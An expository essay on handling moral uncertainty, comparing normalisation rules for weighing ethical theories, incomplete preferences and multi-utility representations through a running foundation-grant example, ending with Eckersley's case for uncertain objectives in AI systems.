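Cotton-Barratt and colleagues judge the rules by a principle of equal say, which holds that theories with equal credence should have equal influence over what a person does. Someone uncertain about morality doesn't want her method of handling the uncertainty to favour one side, but an exchange rate can do so. In Hedden's population case, total utilitarianism prevails unless she is almost certain of the average view.

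They first test the principle on theories of different shapes. A top-heavy theory puts most options close to the best and a few far below, while a bottom-heavy theory puts most close to the worst and a few far above. Suppose a top-heavy theory gives nine options a value of 10 and a tenth option 0. The average is 9, so the best options are 1 above the average and the worst is 9 below it. If a bottom-heavy theory gives nine options 0 and the tenth 10, these gaps are reversed. Sepielli's rule therefore makes the top-heavy theory count nine times as much as the bottom-heavy one, and Sen's rule does the opposite. It is hard to think of a reason for either result, since each theory is the other turned upside down.

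This explains why C won under Sen's rule. Type 1 is top-heavy, with B close to the best option, and type 3 is very bottom-heavy, so the rule shrinks type 1 and enlarges type 3.

Range normalisation treats those two shapes alike, but it has trouble with another pair. Under a bipolar theory, options fall into two groups with little difference in value within each, as they might if all that mattered was whether an act violated someone's rights. An outlier theory rates most options about the same and a few as extremely good or extremely bad. Suppose one theory puts fifty options at 0 and fifty at 1, and another puts ninety-eight at 0.5, one at 0 and one at 1. Both have a range of 1. But two randomly chosen options often differ by the whole range under the bipolar theory, and usually don't differ at all under the outlier theory. The standard deviations are 0.5 and about 0.07, so equalising the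 variance gives the outlier theory about seven times the range of the bipolar one.

The hypothetical case of Sophie shows a problem with range normalisation. She has 1% credence in an absolutist view that forbids lying and 99% in a form of utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. A murderer is at her door, and she can save her family by lying. Under range normalisation, the lie is as bad on the absolutist view as forcing ten billion people to live in agony is on the utilitarian one. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues observe that she shouldn't lie even if her credence in absolutism were 0.000001%, since a hundred-millionth of ten billion lives is still a hundred lives. They find this incredible and reject range normalisation partly because of it.

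They don't work out what Sophie should do if she equalises the variance, and doing so may not help her much. Suppose every happy life counts as 1, every life of agony counts as −1, and the lie would save four people. If the absolutist view treats every act as either permitted or forbidden, the gap in value between permitted and forbidden acts is at least two standard deviations, however many acts are in each group. At 1% credence, this counts against lying by at least 0.02 standard deviations. Four lives outweigh that only if one standard deviation on the utilitarian view is less than about 200 lives. But variance depends on squared distances from the mean, so rare extremes have a large effect on it. If one option in a trillion reached ten billion lives in either direction, the standard deviation would be about 10,000 lives, and Sophie should still tell the murderer where her family is.

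Two other rules pass the tests of shape. One equalises the average distance from the median option, and the other equalises the average gap between two options. With only three options, both quantities are fixed fractions of the range, so both rules agree with Lockhart's in the foundation's case. The median rule gives a much better result for Sophie, because the one-in-a-trillion options add only a hundredth of a life to the average distance. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think intuitions about cases can't settle whether variance or one of these rules is best, so they look for proofs.

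### Two proofs, and what they assume

The first proof measures a theory's "say" by its distance from the nearest flat theory, meaning one that gives every option the same value. A flat theory adds the same amount to every total, so it has no influence on the choice. With three options, type 1 is the point (10, 8, 0) in three-dimensional space, and the nearest flat point is (6, 6, 6). By Pythagoras's theorem, the distance between them is √(16 + 4 + 36), or about 7.48.

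That is the standard deviation, 4.32, multiplied by √3, the square root of the number of options. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave out this factor, which makes no difference to the comparison because it is the same for every theory. For all theories to lie equally far from flatness, they must have the same standard deviation, and therefore the same variance.

The proof assumes that there are finitely many options, that each counts equally, and that straight-line distance is the right measure. If we add up the differences along each axis, the same argument supports the median rule, and if we take only the largest difference along any axis, it supports the range rule. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues favour straight-line distance because it treats all directions alike, but they admit that mathematical taste might lead someone to choose another distance. The argument excludes the rules of Sen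 and Sepielli but leaves an infinite family of others.

The other proof borrows the idea of voting power, which is a voter's chance of deciding an election when she knows nothing about how the others will vote. It runs roughly like this:

1. Start in ignorance of how a person's credence is spread over the possible theories, and add a tiny amount of credence to one of them.
2. The addition usually changes nothing. It matters only when two options are almost tied for first place, and the chance that it reverses their order is proportional to the gap between them on the favoured theory.
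3. To give all theories an equal chance of changing the decision, we therefore have to equalise their average gaps.
4. But a change also matters more on a theory where the gap is larger. If we multiply the chance of a change by the improvement it brings, each gap is squared.
5. The average squared gap is proportional to the variance. For type 1, the gaps are 2, 8 and 10, and their squares add up to 168, which is nine times 18.67.

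Step 4 requires a unit for measuring the improvement, and the theories don't include one. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues require the improvement to be measured on the same scale that the person uses to choose. Only variance normalisation meets this requirement while giving every theory the same expected improvement.

They also assume that the probabilities are smooth and well behaved, and make three assumptions about ignorance: no option is more likely than any other to turn out well across the theories, the probabilities rule out almost no pattern of values, and the chance that one option is available doesn't depend on which others are.

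The last of these is often false, since a foundation that can give all its money to either of two groups can usually divide it between them. The first requires more ignorance than the trustees have, because they can be fairly sure in advance that no deliberation will end in a recommendation to burn the money. As with voting power, these failures may be acceptable in a standard of fairness meant to apply before anybody knows the votes. But they mean that equal say in the proof doesn't guarantee equal influence over any actual grant.

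### Adding a second copy of an option

Suppose two charities could each carry out grant A equally well, and the trustees list them separately. Nothing morally important has changed, but the averages and spreads across the options, of which there are now four, are different.

| | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three options | 4.32 | 4.11 | 44.97 | −0.09 | 0.16 | −0.07 |
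| With a copy of A | 4.12 | 4.24 | 42.06 | −0.05 | 0.18 | −0.08 |

The columns for the three types give the standard deviations. B still ranks first, but A now ranks above C. If the split grant fell through and the trustees kept their scale, they would spend everything on people alive today, whereas with a shorter list they would have spent it all on future generations.

Copies affect every rule in the foundation's table except the range rule, because a copy of an existing option can't create a new best or worst. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a forum post by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, makes this general point. Armstrong had worked on these rules with Cotton-Barratt, Ord and MacAskill, but ended up preferring a different rule from theirs.

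He is more worried about differences that everyone agrees don't matter. Suppose the next disaster is equally likely to be a drought or a flood, and the trustees have to plan for both. On verdict P only the response to a drought matters, and on verdict Q only the response to a flood. Now suppose the report of a flood is equally likely to arrive in blue or black ink, so that a complete plan has separate instructions for each. If every plan counts equally, many of them combine a good response to one colour with a bad response to the other, and these partly cancel. The standard deviation on Q falls by a factor of √2, so after rescaling Q counts for about 1.4 times as much as before.

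The range rule avoids this problem, because the best plan still responds well to both kinds of flood and the worst still responds badly to both. Armstrong calls it the dumbest of the rules but finds it has the best formal properties. Otherwise he doesn't find it especially attractive, because he doesn't see why the worst possible outcome should matter so much and suspects the rule could leave the person open to extortion. He most likes the rule that equalises the gap between average and best, since he thinks an agent's job is to get from a random policy to the best one. All the rules agree in one easy case that Armstrong mentions elsewhere, where the verdicts are equally credible and swapping the options turns one verdict into the other.

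A commenter on the post defends variance on practical grounds. When there are too many possible actions to list, nobody can be sure of finding the best and the worst, but one can estimate the variance of their values from a random sample. This is an advantage for a machine with a huge number of options, though Sophie's case suggests some caution, because a random sample would almost certainly miss the one-in-a-trillion options that accounted for most of the variance.

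Range normalisation has a weakness too, because adding an option that nobody would choose can affect the result. Suppose the trustees also list a project (D) that would do nothing for people alive now and endanger future generations, worth 0 on type 1, −50 on type 2 and −500 on type 3. The ranges become 10, 60 and 600, so types 2 and 3 lose most of their influence, and A wins with 0.5 against 0.43 for B. A also wins under variance normalisation. In the comments on *intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory*, Armstrong's outline of the axioms behind these rules, one reader objects that nobody should be able to favour one moral theory over another by adding impossible outcomes to the model. The objection seems even stronger when the outcome is possible but every verdict is against it.

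### Choosing how much each option counts

Copies cause trouble because every listed option counts equally. If the trustees gave A a third of the total weight and split that third equally between its two versions, the variances wouldn't change. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use such weights, which mathematicians call a measure, and need a source for them.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues take the probabilities of facing different options from the person's fundamental prior, the credences she would start from before any evidence. They don't use her present credences because these change whenever she learns something, and the exchange rates between theories would change with them. She could then take an option while knowing that, once she had taken it, she would wish she had taken another. On one view of probability, the fundamental prior is simply a fact about her psychology, and on another it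 has to meet certain standards.

Few people could say what prior probability they gave to being offered a particular grant. Gustafsson (2022) objects in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that what a person should do now can't plausibly depend on her past priors. He cites the economist Marcus Pivato's complaint that the measure is an ad hoc addition to make the theory work. He adds that the measure keeps the variance unchanged when someone splits an existing option into two versions, but not when a new option happens to duplicate an old one, because the two together have more prior credence than the original alone.

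The complaint about past priors would also count against using a person's present credences, because on the standard Bayesian account these depend on her priors as well as her evidence. It is harder to answer the objection that we have no way to find out the numbers. This problem is worse if ten different trustees carried out the runs, because each may have a different prior. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that we have to settle on one set of probabilities anyway if we want to coherently combine the preferences of people who disagree about probabilities.

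Another commenter on Armstrong's post suggests a measure that is much easier to find, which weights each option by the probability that a theory picked at random, according to one's credence, favours it. For the foundation, this gives A and C half the weight each and B none. The standard deviations are then 5, 5 and 50, exactly half the ranges, so the result is the same as Lockhart's. A copy of A makes no difference, because the type 1 runs would divide their half between the two versions. Project D makes no difference either, because no verdict ranks it first. The drawback is that the scale for each verdict now depends on which options the other verdicts favour, so a change of credence can also change the exchange rates.

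Another proposal in the same discussion is to give a dollar the same value on every theory, which would avoid judging the theories by outcomes that will never happen. Its proposer later noticed a flaw, which arises when each extra dollar does less good than the one before on some theory. If the trustees spend less on that theory's causes, the next dollar becomes more valuable by the theory's standard. They then have to scale the theory down, so they spend still less, until its causes get nothing.

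### One decision or all of them

Lockhart normalised within each decision, which Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call the narrow approach. They prefer a broad approach that sets the scale once, by averaging the variance over all the sets of options a person might face, weighted by her prior probability of facing each set.

One of their reasons is that every narrow rule can produce cycles, choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A, just as a moral parliament can when it votes on pairs of options. When only two options are available, a narrow rule can consider only which one each theory prefers, so the preference with more credence wins.

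Their more important reason is that a single choice can have high stakes on one theory and low stakes on another. Whether to tell a small lie matters little to most utilitarians and a great deal to a Kantian. A narrow rule removes this difference by giving every theory the same spread in every choice. *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (Baker 2024) gives the example of someone with one-third credence in Kantian ethics and two-thirds in utilitarianism, who could lie to avoid a trivial awkwardness. On the Kantian view, honesty is worth 10 and lying is worth −100. On the utilitarian view, honesty is worth 1 and lying is worth 2. If these numbers share a unit, honesty has an expected value of 4 and lying has −32, but a narrow rule would recommend the lie by two to one.

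The broad approach keeps the difference, as long as the Kantian view also includes enough choices in which little is at stake. But it is very hard to use, because the trustees would need to know where grant B falls among all the options they could conceivably have faced. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept this, and say they are describing what makes a choice correct under uncertainty, which need not be a procedure anyone can follow. That is a fair philosophical distinction, but the foundation was looking for a procedure it could use.

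### Sequences that are worse on every verdict

Gustafsson once defended My Favourite Theory, the rule of following whichever theory one finds most credible. He now thinks that it fails, and that variance normalisation and other methods that use no prior exchange rate fail too. In his main example, a person is evenly divided between two theories and is about to hear an argument that will favour one of them. Suppose it will raise her credence in that theory to 60%.

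- If the argument favours theory 1, she will choose between an option worth 5 on theory 1 and 1 on theory 2, and a compromise worth 4 on both.
- If it favours theory 2, she will choose between an option worth 1 on theory 1 and 5 on theory 2, and the same compromise.

In each case there are only two options, so narrow variance normalisation makes the difference between them equally large under both theories, and the more credible theory decides. She rejects the compromise both times. If theory 1 is true, there is a 60% chance that the argument will favour it, so by that theory's standard her plan has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, while always compromising is worth 4. The numbers are the same if theory 2 is true. She can therefore know before she hears the argument that always compromising would be better, whichever theory is right.

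Gustafsson compares the values on each theory only with other values on the same theory. The argument is therefore awkward for people who turned to normalisation because they doubted comparisons between theories.

The choice she faces depends on which argument she hears, which is slightly odd, and Gustafsson has a longer example without this feature. After she hears the argument, a coin toss decides which of two choices she gets. Both include a compromise worth 6 on each theory. The other option is worth 7 on theory 1 and 1 on theory 2 in one choice, and the reverse in the other. Under the narrow rule, she compromises only when the other option is better on the less credible theory. With credences of 60% and 40%, this plan has an expected value of 5.3 on each theory, compared with 6 for always compromising.

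She could avoid the loss by making a plan at the start and sticking to it. Gustafsson objects that she would then have to ignore the new argument when it came, which doesn't seem conscientious, and that there is nothing special about the moment when she made the plan. She could also calculate the variance over all the plans open to her at the start, but then her present choice would depend on options she can no longer take.

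A fixed exchange rate is a better solution. If one unit of value on each theory counts the same, the compromise beats the alternative by 4 to 3.4 in both of the original choices. She rejects the compromise after an argument for theory 1 only if a unit on theory 2 counts for less than half a unit on theory 1, and after an argument for theory 2 only if it counts for more than two units on theory 1, so no fixed rate leads her to reject it in both choices. Gustafsson says that expected value avoids the problem as long as the rates stay the same, even if they are arbitrary, and that it may be our best approach for this reason.

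So Gustafsson's sequential argument doesn't apply to the broad approach of Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, which sets the exchange rates once from a prior that never changes. His case against that approach rests on the measure. If the trustees normalise over today's three grants, they should write down the resulting exchange rates and keep using them next year, because working out new ones for each grant would expose them to his sequential argument. The rates would be somewhat arbitrary, since a different list of grants would have produced different ones.

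### Equal say for runs that report low stakes

Whether a run should have an equal say depends partly on the purpose of the normalisation, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish three purposes. We might use it to find out how the theories really compare. We might use it to make decisions, deliberately departing from the real comparison to stop high-stakes theories from dominating. Or we might use it to get a workable scale where there is no real comparison to discover. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues don't choose among the three, and they disagree with one another about whether equal say has any bearing on how theories really compare.

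They also consider the objection that we owe fairness to people, not theories. It is hard to see how one could be unfair to Kantianism, as opposed to a Kantian, except perhaps by giving it less credence than it deserves. If a theory implies that little is at stake, then representing it accurately means giving it little influence. Baker makes a similar objection to using normalisation to prevent fanaticism. He argues that it works only by making expected choiceworthiness insensitive to the stakes, and that this drawback outweighs the benefit.

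Suppose one of the foundation's runs ended with almost equal values for the three grants: 5 for A, 5 for B and 5.01 for C. If the trustees normalise over the grants, they scale up the 0.01 difference until the run's values have the same variance as those of a type 1 run, in which the choice of grant matters a great deal. That tiny difference gives the run full influence, whereas three exactly equal values would have given it none, because Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave a completely flat function as it is.

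The size of the hundredth means nothing if the trustees know only the run's utilities for the grants, because each utility function has an arbitrary unit. But the run may also have assigned a value to something outside the choice, such as keeping a clinic open for a year, and then its indifference between the grants has a definite meaning.

For example, two runs might each assign 10 to keeping the clinic open and 0 to closing it. The first run assigns 0 and 10 to two grants, and the second assigns them 0 and 0.1. If the trustees normalise over the grants alone, the runs have equal influence over which grant to make. If they normalise over all four options, weighted equally, the standard deviations are 5 and about 4.3. Dividing by these gives both runs the same overall variance, but the difference between the grants becomes 2 units on the first run and about 0.02 on the second, so the second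 run has hardly any influence over the grant.

The broad approach can therefore preserve a run's conclusion that little is at stake in one choice, but not a conclusion that everything matters less than people think, because normalising would scale that run's values back up to the standard variance. If the trustees regard the second kind of conclusion as evidence and can express it in a shared unit, normalising discards that evidence. They might still normalise as a precaution, if they were more worried about a run that exaggerated the stakes than about ignoring one that correctly found them to be small.

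The case for giving each run equal say is stronger if ten different trustees carried out one run each than if one trustee carried out all ten. A trustee who did only one run could fairly complain if the method discounted her conclusions because of the scale she happened to write them on, but a trustee who did all ten could not. Elections similarly give one vote each to a citizen who barely cares about the result and a citizen whose livelihood depends on it.

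## Sets of utility functions, from 1962 to the present

The trustees could also refuse to set an exchange rate between the verdicts. They would keep the utility functions from all ten runs and rank one grant above another only if every function did. If the functions ranked two grants differently, those grants would stay unranked, so the trustees would give up completeness, the first of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions.

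Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves thought it "very dubious" whether treating completeness as valid is appropriate or even convenient (quoted in McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2021, *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*). *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), by the mathematician Robert Aumann, gave the first systematic theory without it. Aumann thought that completeness, unlike the other conditions, was hard to accept even as a standard for rational people.

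Aumann kept a single utility function but asked less of it. If someone prefers x to y, the function gives x the higher number, but a higher number no longer implies a preference. The trustees' weighted average under range normalisation, which was 0.5 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.5 for C, is a function of Aumann's kind, because it agrees with every comparison on which the runs are unanimous. But it also puts B above A, which the runs dispute, and nobody could tell from the numbers alone which comparisons were unanimous. (Aumann (1964), in a correction under the same title, withdrew one of his theorems as first stated. It does hold for preferences defined by finitely many linear functions, such as the trustees' three.)

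The philosopher Isaac Levi argued in 1986 that people often have to choose before they have resolved a conflict between their values. He held that a rational act need only be "admissible", not necessarily the best.

Leaving two options unranked is different from finding them equally good. If A and C were equally good, any small improvement to A would make it better than C. But types 2 and 3 put A at the bottom and C at the top, so a slightly improved A is still unranked against C.

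### A theorem for incomplete preferences

To recover exactly which comparisons someone makes, one generally needs several functions. The economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved the standard result in 2004, and Leonetti (2022), in *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries*, restates and extends it. Suppose someone's preferences over lotteries are transitive and meet the independence condition and a continuity condition, but may leave some lotteries unranked. Then there is a set U of utility functions such that

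p ≿ q exactly when E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in U.

Here p ≿ q means that lottery p is at least as good as lottery q, and E_p[u] is the average value of u under p. Economists call this an expected multi-utility representation.

Looking at changes from one lottery to another shows why it holds. Lloyd Shapley and Manel Baucells used this geometry in 1998, as McCarthy and colleagues explain.

1. Write each lottery as a list of probabilities for A, B and C. Moving from C for certain to B for certain adds 1 to the probability of B and subtracts 1 from the probability of C.
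2. By independence, whether a change is an improvement doesn't depend on where one starts, or on whether one makes the whole change or half of it.
3. By transitivity, two improvements in a row make an improvement. The improvements therefore form a convex cone, a wedge of directions that spreads out from a single point.
4. By continuity, the wedge includes its own edges.
5. A wedge of this kind is the overlap of a number of half-spaces, where each half-space contains everything on one side of a flat boundary. Each half-space consists of the changes that don't lower the average of some utility function, and those functions make up the set.

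Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem covers the case where the preferences are also complete (and not indifferent between everything). The wedge is then a half-space, so one function is enough.

Different sets can define the same wedge. We can multiply any function in the set by a positive number or add a constant to it, and the same changes still count as improvements. We can also add a weighted average of functions already in the set, because a change that lowers none of them can't lower their average. Apart from adding limits of such averages, these are the only ways to change the set without changing the wedge.

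The method therefore doesn't need a common unit. The trustees compare the values of two grants only within each function, so the result is the same whether a type 3 run returned 0, 10 and 100 or 0, 1 and 10. They also don't need credences, because the two type 3 runs can keep them from ranking one grant above the other as effectively as the five type 1 runs can.

Complications arise only when there are infinitely many outcomes. A foundation that can divide its money in any proportion has too many possible splits to fit in a numbered list, even an infinite one. Leonetti shows that, for lotteries with finitely many possible results, his version of the theorem holds if and only if the outcomes can be put in such a list. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok's original version covers the divisible grant but assumes a stronger form of continuity.

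### Nothing is ruled out

The set does not help the trustees with the three grants in the foundation's case. This table shows the verdicts on a scale from 0 to 1 and adds two mixtures.

| Function | A: people alive now | B: split | C: future generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Type 2 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Type 3 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Equal mix of types 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Equal mix of types 1 and 3 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.5 |

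An option is maximal if no available alternative is better on every function in the set. A beats B and C on type 1, C beats A and B on type 2, and B beats C on type 1 and A on type 2. So all three grants are maximal, and the trustees may choose any of them. The set does exclude the project that would endanger future generations and do nothing for people alive now, because every run puts it below both A and B. (Unlike under range or variance normalisation, listing that project has no effect on how the other three compare.)

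A stricter rule permits only options that are best on at least one function. *Conditional Choice with a Vacuous Second Tier* calls such options E-admissible and gives a general definition that also covers uncertainty about facts. On the ten verdicts as they stand, A and C pass and B fails. This is odd, because B would pass in a straight choice against A, where types 2 and 3 favour it, or against C, where type 1 favours it. It fails only when A and C are both available. These results don't contradict any ranking of the options, since the rule doesn't produce one, but a trustee might still want an explanation.

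B passes if the trustees admit mixtures. On an equal mix of types 1 and 2, B gets 0.7 and each of the others gets 0.5, and B is best on any mix of the two that gives type 1 between a third and three quarters of the weight. By the uniqueness part of the theorem, admitting mixtures does not change which comparisons are unanimous, so anyone who starts from the unanimous ranking has no ground for excluding B. A trustee who thinks that one of the verdicts is correct might still object that no run returned the mixture, but her objection relies on a list of which functions are candidates for the truth, as well as on the ranking.

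A compromise option can be maximal without being best on any mixture of the utility functions. Suppose the foundation's runs had all been of types 1 and 3. B would still be maximal, since it beats C on one function and A on the other. But it would not be best on any mixture of the two, because a lottery with an 85% chance of A and a 15% chance of C is worth 0.85 on type 1 and 0.15 on type 3, while B is worth only 0.8 and 0.1. In general, with finitely many options and functions, an option is best on some mixture exactly when no lottery over the alternatives beats it on every function. In the actual case, B is best on some mixture because of type 2, on which B is worth 0.6 and this lottery 0.15.

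### Rough exchange rates

The set leaves everything open because it allows every possible exchange rate, including absurd ones. Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, observed that economists had discussed only two extremes in comparing people's welfare, full comparability and none at all, although many ordinary judgements need something in between. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, recounts Sen's example of Nero and the burning of Rome. We can be sure the other Romans lost more than Nero gained without having an exact rate for converting his pleasure into their suffering.

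Sen modelled this by summing people's utilities with weights known only to lie within certain limits. One outcome is better than another if its total is higher for every permitted choice of weights. This rule ranks more pairs of outcomes than unanimity does, but fewer than a single set of weights would.

The trustees can do the same with verdicts. Suppose they keep their credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, put each verdict on the 0 to 1 scale, and multiply type 3 by an unknown positive number k, because they are unsure how much is at stake on it. The totals are:

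- A: 0.5
- B: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1k = 0.58 + 0.02k
- C: 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × k = 0.3 + 0.2k

B beats A whatever k is, so the trustees can drop A. B beats C if k is below about 1.56, and above that C wins. If the trustees can say only that k is between 0.5 and 10, B and C both remain. If they can narrow it to between 0.5 and 1.5, only B remains.

They could narrow it with the question about keeping a clinic open for a year. Suppose the clinic is worth 1 on the original 0-to-10 scales of types 1 and 2, and the type 3 runs establish only that it is worth between 7 and 12 on their 0-to-100 scale. Then k is between about 0.83 and 1.43, and B wins. If the lower figure were 5 instead of 7, k could be as high as 2, and C could also win.

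This assumes, as range normalisation does, that the 0 to 1 scale gives types 1 and 2 the right sizes relative to each other. To relax that assumption, the trustees can multiply type 2 by a second unknown number, m. B then beats A whenever 0.18m + 0.02k is more than 0.1. If m and k can each be anything from a half to 2, B still beats A except when both are exactly a half, in which case they tie. So the trustees can drop A even if they know the exchange rates only to within a factor of two in either direction. To drop C as well, they need tighter bounds, such as 0.8 to 1.25 for both numbers.

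They can treat the credences in the same way. If k and m are both 1, and types 2 and 3 keep their relative weights, B is best whenever the credence in type 1 is between about 43% and 67%.

Pivato argues that many public decisions need only crude comparisons of welfare, such as whether to spend money on disaster relief or to quarantine a few people to protect millions from a deadly plague. The foundation's case is less favourable, because the plausible range for k includes the value at which B and C swap ranks. Still, knowing that the choice is between B and C, and that it depends on whether type 3's stakes are more than about one and a half times the others', is much more useful than knowing only that it is A, B or C. The trustees can also use this to decide what to ask in the next runs.

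### Choosing among the unranked

If several options remain, the trustees need a further rule. These results apply to the original set, before any rough comparison of stakes.

| Rule | Grants it permits | What it compares between verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Any maximal option | A, B, C | Nothing |
| Best on some verdict | A, C | Nothing |
| Best on some mixture of verdicts | A, B, C | Nothing |
| Highest worst value | B | Levels |
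| Smallest worst shortfall | B | Units |

The worst-value rule gives a definite answer. It picks B because A and C each get 0 on some verdict, while B never gets less than 0.1. But the rule compares the levels of different verdicts, and utility functions have no natural zero. If the trustees add 5 to every type 1 value, no run's preferences change, but the worst values become 0 for A, 0.1 for B and 1 for C, so C wins. If they add 5 to types 2 and 3 instead, the worst values are 1, 0.8 and 0, and A wins. Adding constants doesn't change the ranking when the trustees add the verdicts up, so in this respect the worst-value rule is more demanding than expected choiceworthiness.

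The rule also no longer selects B if the trustees may randomise. On the 0 to 1 scale, a coin toss between A and C has an expected value of 0.5 on every verdict, whereas B's worst value is 0.1.

Measuring how far each option falls short of the best option on each verdict avoids the problem of levels, because a constant added to all of a verdict's utilities cancels out. On the 0 to 1 scale, the largest shortfall is 1 for A, 0.9 for B and 1 for C, so B wins narrowly. But with the runs' original numbers, the largest shortfalls are 100, 90 and 10, so C wins easily. The result again depends on the choice of unit, which the set was supposed to make unnecessary.

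The trustees could avoid both comparisons by deferring the decision, in line with Yudkowsky's advice to leave options open. But waiting is also an option with a value on each verdict, so the lack of a ranking between the grants doesn't by itself show that they should wait. In the bargaining example where the money stayed in the bank, waiting was worth 0 on types 1 and 2 and 0.9 on type 3. C is worth 0, 1 and 1, so waiting is no better than C on type 1 and worse on types 2 and 3. Deferral makes sense if the trustees expect to learn something in the meantime, such as a better estimate of k, and if learning it is worth the delay.

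### Trades that end in a worse version of the same grant

Someone who may choose any maximal option can reach a bad result through a series of permissible steps. Suppose the foundation has promised grant A.

1. An adviser suggests switching to C. The two grants are unranked, so the trustees may agree, and they do.
2. A second adviser suggests switching from C to A⁻, which is the same as A except that a pointless fee uses up some of the money. Every run puts A⁻ slightly below A. But type 1 still puts it far above C, and the other two types put it below C, so the trustees may agree again.

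They now have A⁻, but could have had A by doing nothing. Gustafsson's example of a person who changes her exchange rates after each argument had a similar result, but here the trustees' verdicts never change.

If the trustees know about both offers in advance, they can compare whole plans. Ending with A⁻ is worse than keeping A on every utility function, so that plan isn't maximal. For offers that arrive unannounced, Elliott Thornley suggests that an agent should never choose an option it ranks below one it has already turned down. The trustees would then refuse the second switch, because they rank A⁻ below A, which they gave up earlier. Sami Petersen has proved that agents with incomplete preferences can avoid dominated sequences of choices.

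The drawback is that what the trustees may do depends on their history. A foundation that started with C could accept A⁻, but one that started with A and moved to C could not, even though both now hold C and have the same values. This looks like a concern with sunk costs. A defender can answer that the two foundations are in different positions, because only the second would end up with a worse grant than the one it started with.

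The trustees could instead choose one weighted mixture at the outset, with positive weight on every verdict, and always follow it. They would never end up with A⁻, because A has a higher value on any such mixture. But they would then behave exactly like people who had settled on an exchange rate. The set would still matter in one way, because they could look back at it and remember that they had picked the rate rather than discovered it, so they would have no reason to defend it against evidence for another.

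### A small bonus in a sealed envelope

In *Take the Sugar* (2010), the philosopher Caspar Hare raised a different puzzle, now known as opaque sweetening. In a version for the foundation, someone tosses a fair coin to decide which of two envelopes contains the order for grant A and which the order for grant C. She then adds a small bonus, worth 0.01 on every verdict, to the left envelope. The trustees must pick an envelope without opening either.

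The left envelope looks better because its average value is higher on every function. On type 1, the bonus raises its average value from 0.5 to 0.51, while the right envelope is worth 0.5. The same is true on types 2 and 3.

But the trustees also know that they would have no such preference if they could see inside. If the left envelope contains A and the bonus, the other contains C, and they do not rank a slightly improved A against C. If the left envelope contains C and the bonus, the other contains A, and they do not rank a slightly improved C against A either. It seems strange to insist on a preference that they are certain to lose when they learn more.

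Hare thinks one should take the bonus. Doody's *Hard Choices Made Harder* shows that the difficulty is more general, because no decision theory for such cases can satisfy all of a handful of individually plausible constraints. Anyone who adopts sets of utility functions is committed to ranking the left envelope higher, because the independence condition implies that improving both possible results of a lottery improves the lottery. Someone who refuses to rank the envelopes must therefore reject independence, and the theorem then no longer applies to their preferences.

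Hare's answer seems right for trustees who defer to idealised deliberations. Each of the ten deliberators would take the left envelope if told only what the trustees know. They would disagree after opening it, but that is no reason to overrule all of them now.

### Which verdicts belong in the set

A set has no weights, so a verdict can't determine the decision just because its numbers are large. But even a verdict with very little credence can prevent two options from being ranked if it differs from the others on which is better. Suppose one of the trustees' thousand runs concluded that it would be better if there were no future generations. That run might put the dangerous project first, which would make the project maximal, along with A, B and C. Further runs can add disagreements but can't remove them, so unless some verdicts are excluded, a more thorough investigation would tend to give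 less guidance.

The trustees might admit only verdicts with a credence of at least 1%. This would exclude the run whose verdict favoured the dangerous project, but the trustees would then have to decide what counts as one verdict, which is also a problem for My Favourite Theory. If small differences among the type 1 runs made them count as separate verdicts, every version of the type 1 view could fall below 1%.

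Partial comparability has its own boundary problem. With m and k between 0.5 and 2, A never does better than a tie with B, so the trustees drop it. If they widen the limits slightly, to a factor of 2.1, m and k can both fall to about 0.476. At those values, B's total is about 0.495 and A's is still 0.5, so A becomes permissible again. The trustees wanted to avoid the false precision of a single exchange rate, but they now need two exact limits, and nobody could defend choosing 2 over 2.1.

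This complaint is fair, but an arbitrary boundary does less harm than an arbitrary rate if the trustees try several boundaries. Unlike A and C, B is permissible under all limits that include the rates they started with. A becomes permissible only when they allow type 2 to count for less than about half of what the 0 to 1 scale gives it. The trustees can report these conclusions without choosing a boundary, and readers can see from each one how uncertain about the rates they would have to be to reject it.

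### Uncertain objectives for machines

Some writers on AI have argued that machines should have objectives of this kind. In 2019 Peter Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argued that a system whose decisions affect people's lives, such as one that allocates doctors' time, shouldn't use an objective that ranks every pair of outcomes. His reason comes from population ethics, where philosophers have shown that several attractive principles can't all be true together. One such result, due to Gustaf Arrhenius, uses a cycle of this sort:

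1. Start with a population in which everyone is equally and extremely happy. Making them happier still, and adding many people whose lives are barely worth living, doesn't make things worse.
2. It is at least as good to have the same number of people all at one level, only a little above that of the people who were added.
3. It is better still if everyone in this equal population is slightly happier.
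4. But the original population is at least as good as any population of people whose lives are barely worth living.

The original population would then have to be better than itself, so any complete and consistent ranking must reject at least one of the steps outright. Eckersley suggests that the machine should instead be uncertain about the steps, and considers two ways to represent this uncertainty.

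The first is a ranking that leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked, as a set of utility functions does. He proves that at least two steps in the cycle must then be uncertain. If only the fourth were uncertain, the first three would together imply that the last population is better than the original, which would rank the pair that was supposed to be unranked. Two utility functions can achieve this minimum. If one violates only the third step and the other violates only the fourth, the set leaves those two comparisons open and keeps the first two.

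The second is a probability distribution over complete rankings. Each ranking violates at least one of the four steps, so the steps' probabilities of being violated add up to at least 1, and at least one of these probabilities must be 25% or more. In a cycle of n steps, at least one must be 1/n or more.

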